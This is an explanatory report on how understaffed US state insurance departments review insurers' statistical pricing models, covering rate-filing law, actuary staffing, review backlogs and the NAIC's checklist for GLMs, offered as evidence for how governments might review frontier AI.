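# Can regulators with few technical staff meaningfully review complex models submitted for approval? Evidence from insurance and its bearing on frontier AI

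## What is a model approval, and what would count as a meaningful review?

In most of the United States, an insurer that wants to change its home or car insurance prices has to send the new prices and its evidence for them to the state's insurance department (the name varies by state). This submission is called a rate filing, and it often includes a statistical model that predicts which customers will cost the insurer more. Department staff read the filing, ask the insurer questions and, in many states, can refuse the new prices. When the prices are based on a model, this decision is loosely called "model approval", although the department is approving the rates and the model is part of the insurer's evidence for them.

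A department with few technical staff may not be able to review these models well. The models have become harder to understand, and the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), a draft white paper from the state regulators' own association, acknowledged that many departments had no actuary in house or little money to hire one. A reviewer who cannot follow a model can still approve it, and policyholders then pay the prices it produces. Governments that want to judge the most capable AI systems face a similar difficulty, because developers know far more about their systems than officials do. Insurance departments have worked with that disadvantage for years, under dozens of different state laws, and their experience is some of the best evidence available on what reviewers with few technical staff can and cannot do.

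### The people and the models

States regulate insurance in the United States. The Supreme Court opened the way to federal control in 1944 by holding that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, but Congress returned regulation to the states the next year in the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Each state's insurance department is run by a commissioner, who is either appointed by the governor or elected. The commissioners' joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), writes guidance and runs shared services but has no authority over insurers. The NAIC stressed in its 2020 draft that its advice could not change any state's legal standard.

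Actuaries do much of the work on both sides. They use statistics to estimate the cost of uncertain future events. An insurer's actuary estimates what next year's claims will cost and proposes prices to match. A department's actuary checks the data, assumptions and method behind that estimate.

The most common model in home and car insurance is the generalized linear model (GLM). It adds up a policyholder's characteristics, each with its own weight, and passes the sum through a fixed function to get an expected loss:

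μ = g⁻¹(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here μ is the expected loss, each x is a characteristic, each β is the weight that the model learned from past claims, and g is the "link" function. Insurers usually choose the logarithm for g, which turns the sum into a product. A weight of 0.182 for a house near dry brushland then becomes a multiplier of about 1.20, and a weight of −0.105 for a clay tile roof becomes about 0.90. Multipliers applied to the premium are called rating factors. If the base premium is $1,000, the premium for a house with both features is $1,000 × 1.20 × 0.90, or $1,080. The insurer can depart from the model's numbers, so a reviewer has to look at both the factors the model produced and the ones the insurer selected.

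Two other kinds of model are harder to inspect. A tree-based model, such as a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, combines many branching if-then rules and has no single weight for each characteristic. A catastrophe model simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, wildfires or hailstorms to estimate losses that are too rare to predict from past claims.

### The legal test

Nearly every state applies the same three-part standard, with local variations: rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The NAIC's *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation*, a draft white paper published for comment in June 2026, explains each part in plain terms. To see how a rate can fail, suppose an insurer expects to pay $900 a year in claims on a home and $300 in expenses.

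A price of $2,000 would be excessive, because $800 of it would be profit. A price of $1,000 would be inadequate, because the insurer would lose $200 on every such policy and might one day be unable to pay claims. Prices would be unfairly discriminatory if two neighbouring houses had the same construction, roof and chance of a claim, but the insurer charged one owner 25% more because she seldom compares prices, which doesn't affect the cost of insuring her. Insurers may lawfully charge more for a roof that burns more easily, because it costs more to insure, but some states forbid the use of certain characteristics, such as race or religion, even if statistics link them to cost.

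State definitions can be narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0752*, a homeowners insurance law that takes effect in July 2027, a rate is inadequate only if it endangers the insurer's solvency.

The three parts make different demands on a reviewer. Someone with total premiums, total claims and a reasonable view of inflation can judge whether premiums are too high or too low overall without examining the pricing model. Unfair discrimination concerns price differences between customers, which the model produces. Premiums can be right on average but too high for one group and too low for another, so a shortage of modelling skill is likely to hurt this part of the review most.

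### The path of a filing

An insurer might want to raise its homeowners prices by 9% and introduce a new GLM at the same time. Its staff upload the proposed rates, rating manual, supporting exhibits and model documentation to the System for Electronic Rates and Forms Filing (SERFF), an online platform that the NAIC created. NAIC's *State-Specific Processes* describes each state as using SERFF under its own rules. The insurer pays a fee and the filing joins a queue. The public can often view filings, and Big I New York's tutorial, *How to Search for Insurance Carrier Filings Using SERFF*, shows how to download them state by state.

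A reviewer first checks that the filing is complete, then examines its substance. According to the NAIC's 2026 draft, regulators should examine how many years of claims the insurer used, how it combined sparse local data with data from elsewhere, what trend in repair costs it assumed, and how it justified its expenses and profit. If the insurer used a catastrophe model to set the price, the filing should explain which model it ran and on what data. The draft adds that states vary in how thorough and formal their reviews are.

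If something is missing or looks wrong, the reviewer sends an objection, which is a formal question or statement of a compliance problem that the insurer must answer. The Washington State Legislature's *Rules for responding to an objection letter*, for example, requires a separate response to each objection, with revised exhibits where appropriate. According to SERFF's help page *The Objection Icon*, an objection in SERFF stays open until the insurer submits its response letter. The response may settle the matter or lead to another round. Dorothy Andrews, a behavioural scientist at the NAIC, said in Actuarial Review's *The Search for the Rate Filing Fast Lane* that some filings go through six or seven rounds, a month or two apart, so approval can take up to a year.

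The review ends when the department disapproves the filing or approves it, perhaps after the insurer has changed it. Officials can later check, in a market conduct examination, whether the insurer is charging the prices it filed, and can require refunds if it is not.

ZestyAI, which sells software for analysing filings, studied 20,183 approved filings for homeowners, personal auto and commercial property insurance over the twelve months to 8 May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Regulator Objections Quantified* (2026) reported that 44% drew at least one objection, which added a median of 38 days. Insurance Edge (2026) put the total at more than 35,000 objection letters, or roughly four for each filing that drew any. These are a vendor's figures, and they omit filings that departments refused or insurers withdrew.

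### When the new price can take effect

The law also settles whether a review happens before customers pay the new price or afterwards. The NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) charts the rules state by state as of August 2025. The main types are these:

| Type of law | When the insurer may charge the new rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Only after the department approves it, or after a deadline passes without a refusal | California, personal auto and other personal lines |
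| Flex rating | Without prior approval, if the change stays within a set band | Connecticut, personal lines, changes of up to 6% |
| File and use | After filing; no approval needed, but the department may disapprove later | Wisconsin, property and casualty lines |
| Use and file | Immediately, with the filing to follow within a set period | Illinois, homeowners, within 10 days |
| No file | Immediately; the insurer keeps records in case the commissioner asks | Wyoming, competitive markets |

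In some states, the type of filing rule depends on the size of the change. Alabama requires prior approval for overall increases of 10% or more, even in commercial lines that otherwise follow file and use. This kind of threshold saves effort, but it can miss a new model that sharply raises or lowers individual customers' prices without changing the average. Kentucky addresses this by requiring prior approval when a change would move any single policy's premium by more than 25% within twelve months.

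Prior approval is often the strictest arrangement, but many of these laws contain a "deemer", a clause that treats a filing as approved if the department does not refuse it within a fixed time. A department with a long queue can therefore approve a filing simply by running out of time. The limit is commonly 30 days, though South Carolina allows 60, and Michigan allows 15 for some property lines, with a possible extension of 15 more.

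A deadline's effect depends on its exceptions. California's chart entry lists a 60-day deemer and an outer limit of 180 days, subject to hearings and extraordinary circumstances. Yet the median approved filing there took 252 days in ZestyAI's data, so the limit evidently does not hold in many cases. In the same data, rate changes in Wisconsin cleared in under a day, but this is a poor comparison of reviewers' speed because Wisconsin does not require approval.

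### The terms on the AI side

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not the next.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model programs with known security holes and count how many it exploits. The most similar test in a rate filing is the validation test, in which the insurer compares its model's predictions with claims it did not use to build the model.

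A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot give serious help to someone building a weapon, and support this with evaluation results and an account of its safeguards. Governments can leave some of the checking to third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside both developer and government that test models or review developers' safety claims.

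### Four tests of a meaningful review

In this report, a review is meaningful if the reviewer gets the information needed, can find a material fault, can change the outcome, and does so in time. These are the tests of information, detection, effect and timeliness.

A meaningful review requires sufficient information from the filing and the answers to follow-up questions. Even a skilled reviewer lacks this if she receives a table of rating factors but no account of the data behind them.

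Detection is the ability to find a fault serious enough to put the rates in breach of the legal standard. Objections are a poor measure of it. Consultants at the actuarial firm Milliman used language models to sort recent objection letters by theme, and Actuarial Review reported that many of the prevalent themes concerned following instructions, completing checklists and adhering to guidelines. Such objections may be sensible, since an incomplete filing leaves the reviewer short of information, but they do not show that anyone found a flaw in a model. Disapprovals are also a poor measure, because a department may refuse a filing over a missed deadline or inadequate support without establishing that the rates were unsound, as the NAIC's 2026 draft notes.

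A review has effect if its finding can change what happens, through a refusal, a forced revision or a refund. It is timely if the change comes before the harm, or at least while someone can still undo it. Delay can also do harm. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI complained to Insurance Journal that an insurer whose filing is stuck in objections keeps selling policies at a price it has already shown to be too low. The complaint is fair if the insurer's numbers are right, but the review is supposed to establish whether they are.

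A recent dispute in Illinois shows how a review can pass one test and fail another. In 2025 State Farm raised its homeowners rates there by an average of about 27%. According to Capitol News Illinois, the typical policy rose from $1,700 to about $2,175 a year, and the increase took effect on 15 July for new customers and 15 August for renewals. On 10 July, *Gov. Pritzker's Statement on State Farm's Insurance Rate Hikes* (2025) called the company's catastrophe loss figures "entirely inconsistent" with the insurance department's own analysis. State Farm said catastrophe losses in Illinois had risen because of hail, according to *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes* (Amacher, 2026).

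If the governor was right, the department had enough information to do its own calculations and found a material fault before any customer paid the new price. This did not change the rates, because Illinois law did not prohibit excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory homeowners rates, and the department could not reject a filing on those grounds (NPR Illinois, 2025). NPR Illinois called Illinois the only such state, but *Pritzker signs bills allowing state to review insurance rate hikes* (Hancock, 2026) put Wyoming in the same position.

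The opposite failure is easier to miss. Suppose the only available reviewer in a prior approval state has no training in statistics. She receives a full filing, confirms that every exhibit is there, and approves it in three weeks. She has the information and the power to refuse, and she is quick, but she cannot tell whether the model overcharges a group of customers.

Under the new Illinois law, review of homeowners insurance rates will meet the effect test. From July 2027 the department will be able to find a rate excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory and, after a hearing if the insurer asks for one, end its use and order rebates. Insurers may still charge new rates as soon as they file them. The department has 15 days to identify a filing as incomplete and 60 days from a complete filing to give notice of any fault. Neither side can waive or extend the 60 days, and if the department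 misses that deadline, the filing is treated as compliant. At the pace Andrews described, 60 days allows one round of questions, or perhaps two.

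## How many technical reviewers do insurance departments have, and how much must they review?

The Illinois insurance department employed four property and casualty actuaries at the end of 2020. Only five states had more, and nineteen had none. These actuaries, who work on insurance for homes, cars and businesses, are usually the people in a department best trained to examine a pricing model. Unless Illinois has hired many more since then, a very small group will have to meet the 60-day limit in its new law.

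### The reviewers

According to the NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021), which uses figures that departments report themselves, insurance departments had 10,857 full-time-equivalent staff on 31 December 2020. The report classes about 1,194 of these positions (11.0%) as "actuarial", but 691 of those belonged to analysts who check rates and policy wording, 156 to supervisors and 89 to support staff. Another 161.5 were life and health actuaries. Only 97.5 were property and casualty actuaries, which is less than 1% of the workforce and one-sixth the number of criminal fraud investigators.

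They also had nearly 1,300 financial examiners and analysts, because an insurance department's main job is to make sure insurers can pay claims. Price review has always competed with that work for money and staff.

The few actuaries were also unevenly spread. New York, California, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania had just over half of them, while 33 of the 50 states had one or none. A department with one actuary has no other actuary to check her work, and its harder filings wait when she is ill or leaves.

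| Department, end of 2020 | All staff | Property and casualty actuaries | Property and casualty analysts | Actuarial supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 742 | 14 | 33 | 12 |
| Texas | 1,451 | 11 | 22 | 3 |
| California | 1,417 | 11 | 77 | 1 |
| Florida | 749 | 7 | 30 | 15 |
| Illinois | 262 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Nevada | 88 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Virginia | 181 | 0 | 15 | 7 |
| Georgia | 190 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
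| Wyoming | 26 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A zero in the third column may overstate the shortage. Some supervisors may themselves be actuaries, which would explain why Virginia listed seven actuarial supervisors and no actuaries. Twelve of the 19 states with no property and casualty actuary on staff also had at least part of an actuary's time under contract, and many departments can now send a model to the NAIC's review team. Still, populous states such as Georgia, Michigan and Virginia also have zeros, so the shortage is not limited to small states with small budgets.

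Analysts do much of the routine reviewing. An experienced analyst can check a rate calculation but may not be able to find a fault in a statistical model, and the survey gives no information about training. It also has no category for data scientists or machine learning specialists, so it doesn't show how many departments had one.

National figures are also slow to appear. The NAIC (2023) announced an edition with 2022 data in September 2023. The NAIC's *Publications* page still lists that edition as the latest, though it includes other releases from as recently as summer 2026. The NAIC's *Research & Actuarial Department* page gives August 2026 as the expected date for an edition with 2025 data. The 2020 counts are therefore historical figures, taken before the rise in filings that began around 2022.

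Before then, the national staff total had fallen from 11,532 in 2012 to 10,857 in 2020, though part of the drop probably reflects missing returns. Puerto Rico reported 98 staff in 2016 but is listed with one in 2020.

More recent figures from individual states show only small changes in staffing. The New Hampshire Insurance Department's *The 174th Annual Report* (2025) lists 88 full-time and two part-time positions, compared with 85 full-time equivalents in 2020. A job advertisement from the California Department of Insurance (2025) mentions nearly 1,400 employees, close to the 2020 figure. The Texas department's staff fell by 4.1% between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2024, according to the Texas State Auditor's Office's *Workforce Summary Document*. These are totals for whole departments, and a department could lose half its actuaries without much change in its total.

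### Pay and vacancies

The 2020 survey also lists salary ranges for property and casualty actuaries. New York reported $75,000 to $139,000, California about $114,000 to $169,000, Illinois about $60,000 to $109,000 and New Hampshire about $72,000 to $100,000. Nevada listed a single figure of $141,934. Florida and Louisiana were the only states where the top of the range passed $200,000.

In June 2023 Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (*Are Florida's insurance regulators stretched too thin?*, 2023) that private employers could offer actuaries $200,000 to $300,000. His office was offering $131,725. A candidate who chose the state would therefore give up between a third and more than half of what she could earn privately. Florida's official pay range in 2020 went up to nearly $237,000, so the top of a published range is a poor guide to what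 a recruit will be offered.

Yaworsky's office had six actuaries for eight positions. A retired actuary had come back part time, and two other people were in training but had not committed to long-term contracts. The office had also hired contract actuaries to help with the backlog. This is one state in one year, and a commissioner who wants a bigger budget has reason to stress the pay gap. But the office did have two vacancies and was advertising for both.

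Other states reported similar trouble in less detail. Gennady Stolyarov, the lead property and casualty actuary at Nevada's insurance division, told Actuarial Review that his office lost many experienced people in the "Great Resignation", the wave of job changes after the first year of the pandemic. Scott Fischer, a former chief insurance regulator in New York who now works for the insurer Lemonade, described "a staffing crisis" that probably affected a number of states. In Washington State, the Office of Financial Management's *Office of Insurance Commissioner* (2024) shows 258 staff-years against 277 planned, nine months into the 2024 fiscal year. By then, the programme that reviews rates and policy forms had spent 54% of its annual budget. Unfilled posts could explain the underspending, but so could delayed contracts or purchases.

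Hiring a replacement does not immediately restore the lost capacity. Stolyarov said part of the job "cannot be learned simply from studying actuarial texts", because a reviewer also has to know the office's precedents and what it has asked each insurer before. New reviewers take longer over each filing while they learn this, and an experienced colleague has to spend time teaching them.

### More filings, and bigger changes

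Stolyarov, who has worked at the Nevada division since 2009, gives the fullest available account of how the work changed. He said that in the 2010s the office had the resources "to delve in depth into many of the insurer filings". Its staff could follow exactly what an insurer was doing and suggest refinements, some of which made prices fairer to customers and some of which also made the model more useful to the insurer. A reviewer working at that level would probably pass the detection test, but Stolyarov is judging his own office and no outsider has checked his judgement.

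Insurers then began to file more often. Better technology made filings cheaper to prepare, and companies that had filed every two or three years began to file annually. During the pandemic, car insurers made more filings to adjust their prices to the sudden fall in driving. Then repair and replacement costs rose sharply, and from around early 2022 many insurers filed two, three or four times a year. They also asked for larger increases than before, when requests had been in the low or middle single digits.

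Frequent filing increases the number of reviews and makes each one harder. When an insurer filed every two or three years, Stolyarov could see how the previous change had affected premiums and claims before judging the next one. If the next filing arrives after four months, few claims under the last set of prices have come in, so the reviewer has to infer the effect of those prices.

The Alaska Office of Management and Budget (2019) recorded a rising workload of rate and form filings in the state's property and casualty unit. The insurance division had created a post there to help, but the person in it was also expected to monitor insurers' conduct and recommend corrective action. Reviewers in small departments often have other duties, so a headcount can overstate the time available for filings.

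At 2020 staffing levels, the 20,183 approved filings in ZestyAI's data would come to about 43 a year for each property and casualty actuary or analyst, or just over 200 for each actuary. The true load is heavier because the data leave out refused and withdrawn filings and several other types of property and casualty insurance, though many of the filings counted were simple and some came from states that do not require approval. Reviewing 43 filings a year would be manageable if each took a day or two, but a new pricing model with six or seven rounds of questions takes much longer.

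Insurers, meanwhile, have been automating their work on rate changes. Allstate's staff mapped at least 72 steps, handled by seven groups of people, in a simple rate change, then automated and connected those steps. The company has extended automation to more than 300 of its books of business. Its system can spare regulators some work because it prompts a second look when the analysis suggests no rate change is needed. But it also reduces the work of producing a filing, and nothing comparable has reduced the work of reviewing one.

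### Why a nearly full office slows down

Stolyarov compares his queue to a road where every car can drive at the speed limit in light traffic, but all of them slow down past a certain density. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the same slowdown and how abruptly it happens.

Take an imaginary department that can finish 20 filings a month on average. Filings arrive at random, some take much longer than others, and staff deal with them one at a time in order of arrival. In the simplest model of such a queue, the mean time from arrival to completion is

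W = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of filings the office can finish in a month and λ is the number that arrive. With 16 arrivals, W is 1/(20 − 16), or a quarter of a month. With 19 arrivals, it is 1/(20 − 19), or a full month. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real department.

| Filings arriving each month | Mean time in the office | Average number in the office | Share still open after a month |
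|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | About a week | 4 | 2% |
| 18 | Half a month | 9 | 14% |
| 19 | One month | 19 | 37% |
| 19.5 | Two months | 39 | 61% |
| 20 or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Raising the workload from 16 filings to 19, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the average wait to a month. Losing staff has the same effect if 16 filings still arrive but the office can finish only 17. Nevada had more filings and fewer experienced people at the same time.

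The last column matters in states with a deemer. Under a 30-day deemer, the hypothetical department would miss the deadline on about one filing in 50 if 16 arrived each month, and on more than one in three if 19 arrived.

Real offices are more flexible. They have several reviewers, can handle urgent or simple filings first, and can work late for a while. They can also shorten the queue by spending less time on each filing, but the reviews are then less thorough, and waiting times would not show this.

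Florida law set a 90-day deemer, under which a filing counted as approved if regulators didn't act on it in time. As the backlog grew, the state's insurance office wrote to insurers that it had "been unable to complete the review" because of its increased workload, and asked them to waive the deadline. One insurer, Tower Hill, waived it eight times for a single July 2022 request about roof age. Other requests stayed open for nearly a year or longer, according to the South Florida Sun Sentinel.

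The waivers preserved the regulator's power to refuse increases. But Florida also has a use-and-file option, which lets insurers charge an increase before it is reviewed and refund customers if it proves too high. The waivers did little for customers already being charged this way. The longer the review takes, the more of them will have moved house or changed insurer, making them harder to find and repay. Yaworsky rejected any suggestion that his office would fail to analyse requests properly because they were late, and a spokesman for a consumer-focused watchdog group had heard of no corner-cutting, but these statements can't substitute for an audit of the reviews.

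### Incomplete filings or too few reviewers?

Not everyone accepts that short staffing is the main cause of delay. Dorothy Andrews of the NAIC argues that insurers could save months by sending complete filings. The NAIC publishes a checklist for GLM-based filings, but she still sees filings that lack some of the diagnostics or explanations it lists. She told Actuarial Review that one round of questions might replace six or seven if insurers addressed the likely questions at the start. She also said that regulators have to ask good questions.

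Milliman's analysis of objection letters supports her, because it found many complaints about instructions and checklists. Nickolas Alvarado, a consultant who worked on it, said filers "were not putting in as much detail as they perhaps should". His firm advises insurers, so he had no obvious reason to blame them. The analysis also found many objections that depended on a particular state's laws and customs. Stolyarov suspects that insurers try to save work by sending the same package to every state.

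Milliman's evidence is a count of themes, and a common objection is not necessarily slow to resolve. An insurer may be able to supply a missing exhibit in an afternoon, whereas a question about why a model treats two groups of customers differently could take weeks to answer and weeks more to assess. To show that incomplete filings cause most of the delay, someone would have to add up the days spent on each kind of objection, which can't be done from the themes alone.

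In 2010, Stolyarov advised insurers to include underlying data and formulas, define their acronyms and give specific answers to specific questions. He says the advice is still relevant. If filings already fell short in these ways in 2010, when his office could review them in depth, these faults alone cannot explain why the office struggled after 2022.

In Milliman's work on approval times, Alvarado and his colleagues measured the average number of days from filing to approval in several prior approval states. Each state's average stayed roughly constant over time, though it could rise or fall with changes in staffing and procedure. This suggests that staffing matters when it changes, but that much of the variation between states comes from lasting differences, such as their laws and review practices. It also suggests that the slowdown in Nevada and Florida was not universal. California's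 median of 252 days in ZestyAI's more recent data may be due as much to the state's procedures as to any shortage of staff, since its department is one of the largest in the country.

In Florida, both sides named causes other than bad paperwork. Locke Burt, who ran the insurer Security First, said the state's insurance office was understaffed and had struggled to replace actuaries who left. The office pointed to a surge of filings after the legislature rewrote the state's insurance laws, which forced companies to revise their manuals. Both explanations fit the evidence, and the surge would have made any staff shortage worse.

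Incomplete filings add to the workload. If the imaginary department receives 16 new filings a month and omissions force it to review three of them a second time, it has 19 reviews to do. The average wait for each review rises from a week to a month, not counting the time the insurer takes to reply. If the department had enough staff to handle 40 reviews a month, the same omissions would lengthen the wait from about 1.3 days to 1.4. Insurers are at fault for the omissions, but the size of the delay depends on how much spare capacity the department has.

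Delay can then add to a department's workload by producing more filings. An insurer sets its prices for a particular future period, using an assumption about how costs will rise. Alvarado pointed out that if approval comes much later than expected, the assumption is out of date and the insurer technically ought to revise the rates and file again.

Better paperwork is still the cheapest remedy, and departments with no spare capacity would gain the most from it, but it would help least with filings that contain complex models. Maggie Kong, a former director of predictive modelling at Allstate, said that anything with the word "model" in it tends to draw more and deeper questions. She said regulators now know GLMs well enough to probe them closely, but some of their questions about newer methods are attempts to learn how the technique works. A filing that includes every item on the checklist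 can therefore still be delayed while the reviewer learns the method.

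## How does a reviewer check a conventional statistical pricing model?

Most of the models in home and car insurance filings are still generalized linear models (GLMs), and reviewers have had years to learn how to check them. A GLM has a visible weight for each characteristic, so a reviewer can trace a price back to the numbers behind it. The NAIC has published a list of 79 things to look for. Working through the list takes more patience than mathematics, but knowing what the findings prove is harder, even for a single rating factor.

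### How a weight becomes a rating factor

With the usual logarithmic link, the expected loss, μ, is a product:

μ = e^β₀ × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × …

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The intercept, β₀, sets the level for a policyholder with none of the listed characteristics. For a yes-or-no characteristic, x is 1 if the policyholder has it and 0 otherwise, so its weight, β, gives a rating factor of e^β. A weight of zero gives a factor of 1.00, which doesn't change the price. If x is a quantity, the factor compounds with each unit. For example, a weight of 0.02 for each year of a roof's age raises the price by about 2% a year, or 22% over ten years.

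The insurer chooses what the model predicts. Some insurers model the number of claims and the average cost of a claim separately, then multiply the results. A characteristic with a weight of 0.10 in the first model and 0.15 in the second has a combined factor of e^0.25, or about 1.28.

Software estimates all the weights together by finding the values that best fit past claims, under an assumption about how claims vary around their average. Older "univariate" methods measured the effect of one characteristic at a time. Suppose houses near brushland cost 50% more to insure than other houses, partly because many have wooden roofs. A univariate study would give a brushland factor of 1.50. A GLM that also includes roof type might give 1.25 and attribute the rest to the roofs. An insurer that used the 1.50 factor and then added a surcharge for wooden roofs would be charging twice for some of the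 same losses.

A GLM applies the same multiplier to everyone with a characteristic unless the modeller adds an interaction term, such as β₃x₁x₂, to the model's weighted sum. Without one, a car insurance model with factors for age and sex predicts that men's costs are the same multiple of women's at every age. Adding the term allows the gap to be wide at 18 and vanish by 50.

A GLM factor estimated from 200 houses looks the same in a rating manual as one estimated from 200,000. The difference appears in the standard error, which measures how much the estimated weight would typically vary if the insurer estimated it again from a fresh set of claims.

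### The NAIC's 79 questions

State regulators adopted their white paper on predictive models in April 2021. The NAIC (2025) reprinted it in a draft manual for its own model reviewers, along with a shorter checklist for GLM filings. The white paper covers GLMs in personal car and home insurance, and the NAIC has since added appendices for some other model types.

It sets out four "best practices" for reviewers. The first is to make sure the insurer's chosen factors produce lawful rates. The second is to understand the data and review every aspect of the model. The third is to work out how the model fits into the rating plan, which is the full set of rules for calculating a premium, and whether it improves that plan. The fourth is to leave room for competition and innovation by accepting lawful models, protecting trade secrets and finishing on time.

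A small department will struggle to review every aspect of a model on time, so the regulators ranked their 79 questions, which they called information elements, by when a reviewer needs them.

| Level | When the reviewer needs the information | Elements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin a review | 33 | Each variable's weight and the tests of its significance |
| 2 | To continue with all but the most basic models | 23 | How premiums would change for existing customers |
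| 3 | If earlier answers leave a concern unresolved | 15 | Why a variable should raise or lower losses |
| 4 | If serious concerns remain | 8 | Variables the insurer considered but left out |

The regulators estimated that insurers would already have documents covering more than half of the list. About a quarter of the items would need deeper analysis, so asking for every item in every filing would be expensive for both insurers and regulators.

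Eighteen elements concern the input data. A reviewer can use them to find out whether a model was built on the wrong claims. Insurers often build one model from claims across the country, so she asks which states are in the data and whether they resemble her own. Hurricane losses, for example, should not affect prices in a state without hurricanes. She also asks how the insurer treated duplicates, extreme losses and missing values, including whether customers with missing data get a separate factor.

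Six of the 18 elements, all at Level 1, deal with sub-models, such as a credit score or a catastrophe model whose output feeds into the GLM. The main danger is double-counting. If an insurer leaves hail claims in the GLM's data and then adds a charge from a separate storm model, customers may pay for hail twice.

Reviewers mostly rely on the insurer's own account of its data. Comparing the data's totals with outside reports is a Level 4 step. The regulators assumed that insurers' routine internal audits would catch errors in the underlying records.

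**Building the model.** Another 36 elements cover how the insurer chose its variables, fitted the weights and tested the result. Many of them help to detect overfitting, in which a model matches chance patterns in past claims so closely that it predicts new claims badly. The standard protection is a holdout test, which checks the model against claims that the modeller set aside. The reviewer should ask whether the modeller looked at those claims before finishing the model, because if the modeller kept adjusting the model until it passed, passing no longer shows that it predicts new claims well.

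A holdout test can miss some faults even when the insurer runs it honestly. The NAIC gives the example of a severe winter storm in the third of five years of data. If the insurer divides policies at random, the storm affects both the claims used to build the model and the claims used to test it, so the model can pass even if it gives too much weight to one bad winter. A reviewer checks for this by asking how the model performs in different years.

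The last 25 elements cover the filed rating plan, which turns the model's output into prices. The reviewer compares the factor the model indicates, the factor the insurer uses now and the factor it wants to use. She also checks that the rating manual matches the filing and looks at who would pay more.

The NAIC's 2020 draft includes a sample exhibit for the customer facing the largest increase. An imaginary couple in Reno, aged 33 and 32, see their car premium rise from $2,555 to $2,861.60, or 12%. The exhibit attributes the increase to five changes, of 3.15%, 3.23%, 2.45%, 1.55% and 1.10%, which the reviewer can check by multiplying:

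1.0315 × 1.0323 × 1.0245 × 1.0155 × 1.0110 = 1.12

She now knows that the couple's ages account for more than half of the increase. To find out whether the new age factors are justified, she has to go back to the model.

### One surcharge, from model to price

Imagine that an insurer's model includes a yes-or-no characteristic for a roof more than 20 years old. Its weight is 0.25 and its standard error is 0.10. The indicated factor and its 95% range are:

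e^0.25 = 1.28

e^(0.25 − 1.96 × 0.10) to e^(0.25 + 1.96 × 0.10) = 1.06 to 1.56

The insurer files a factor of 1.50. If the premium before the roof factor is $1,000, an owner with an old roof would pay $1,500 instead of about $1,284.

The NAIC's GLM checklist calls for a spreadsheet of current, indicated and proposed factors, with a highlight wherever the proposed factor differs from the indicated one by more than 10%. The gap here is about 17%, so a reviewer with no training in statistics could see the highlighted cell and ask for an explanation.

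The model's best single estimate is 1.28, so the insurer needs a reason for choosing 1.50, which is near the top of the 95% range. Being within the range is weak justification, because 1.06 is also within it and would mean almost no surcharge.

A reviewer would first want to know the current factor. If it is 1.60, the insurer is moving towards the model's estimate and may be spreading the reduction over several years to avoid sudden changes in premiums. This is common, but owners of old roofs would keep paying more than their estimated cost in the meantime. The NAIC cautions that some states may treat efforts to soften a price change as unfair discrimination if they weaken the link between premiums and expected costs. If the current factor is 1.10, gradual change can't explain the filing, because 1.50 is well above the model's estimate.

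The insurer might instead say that it had too few old roofs to trust the model's estimate. Actuaries deal with thin data by blending an uncertain estimate with a steadier one, such as the current factor or a figure from a larger set of claims. Blending 1.28 with 1.10 gives a factor below 1.28. Blending it with a current factor of 1.60 could give 1.50, but only if the insurer gave the new estimate about 30% of the weight. The reviewer could then ask why the insurer trusts the model so little here but relies on it for other factors.

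She might also ask for the univariate figure from claims in her own state. If houses with old roofs cost 1.5 times as much in claims as other houses there, that may be where the 1.50 came from. But the univariate figure could include losses that the insurer already charges for through other factors, such as the age of the house. In the NAIC's example, a univariate factor of 1.5 and a GLM factor of 1.25 are a plausible pair. A univariate factor of 0.7 beside a GLM factor of 1.25 would be more worrying, because the model would be surcharging a group whose claims look cheaper than average.

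The last possibility is that the insurer chose 1.50 for reasons unrelated to cost. Perhaps owners of old roofs rarely change insurers, or the company wants fewer of them as customers. The checklist includes a question about whether the model accounts for anything other than differences in losses, but an honest answer about the model would not necessarily explain a factor that someone changed afterwards.

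The statistics in the filing help with some of this, but less than their precision suggests.

**The p-value.** The weight is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is about 0.012. If old roofs made no difference and the model's other assumptions held, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur about 1.2% of the time. The NAIC advises reviewers to question p-values above 5%, so this variable passes. But the test compares the estimate with a factor of 1.00, so the result is evidence for some surcharge, not for 1.50 specifically.

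Even that evidence is weaker if the insurer tried many variables. If it tested 100 unrelated characteristics, none of which affected losses, the chance that at least one would have a p-value this low is about 71%. Statisticians call this kind of search data dredging. The NAIC gives a more extreme example, in which an insurer tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If none of the 1,000 had a real effect, a reviewer would expect about one to reach that level by luck.

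A **holdout test** can show that the model predicts claims it was not built on, which is good evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence about any one factor. Suppose the insurer built the model on 70% of its data and kept 30% for testing. Standard errors grow as data shrinks, so an estimate of the roof weight from the holdout data would have a standard error of about 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. The gap between 1.28 and 1.50 is about the same size on that scale, so the holdout estimate could easily fall near either number by chance.

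To make a quantile plot, the insurer sorts policies by predicted loss, divides them into equal groups and plots the average predicted and actual loss in each group. The checklist calls for at least 20 groups, plots for both the state and the whole country, and data that the insurer did not use to build the model. If actual losses rise in step with predicted losses, the model is good at telling low-loss policies from high-loss ones.

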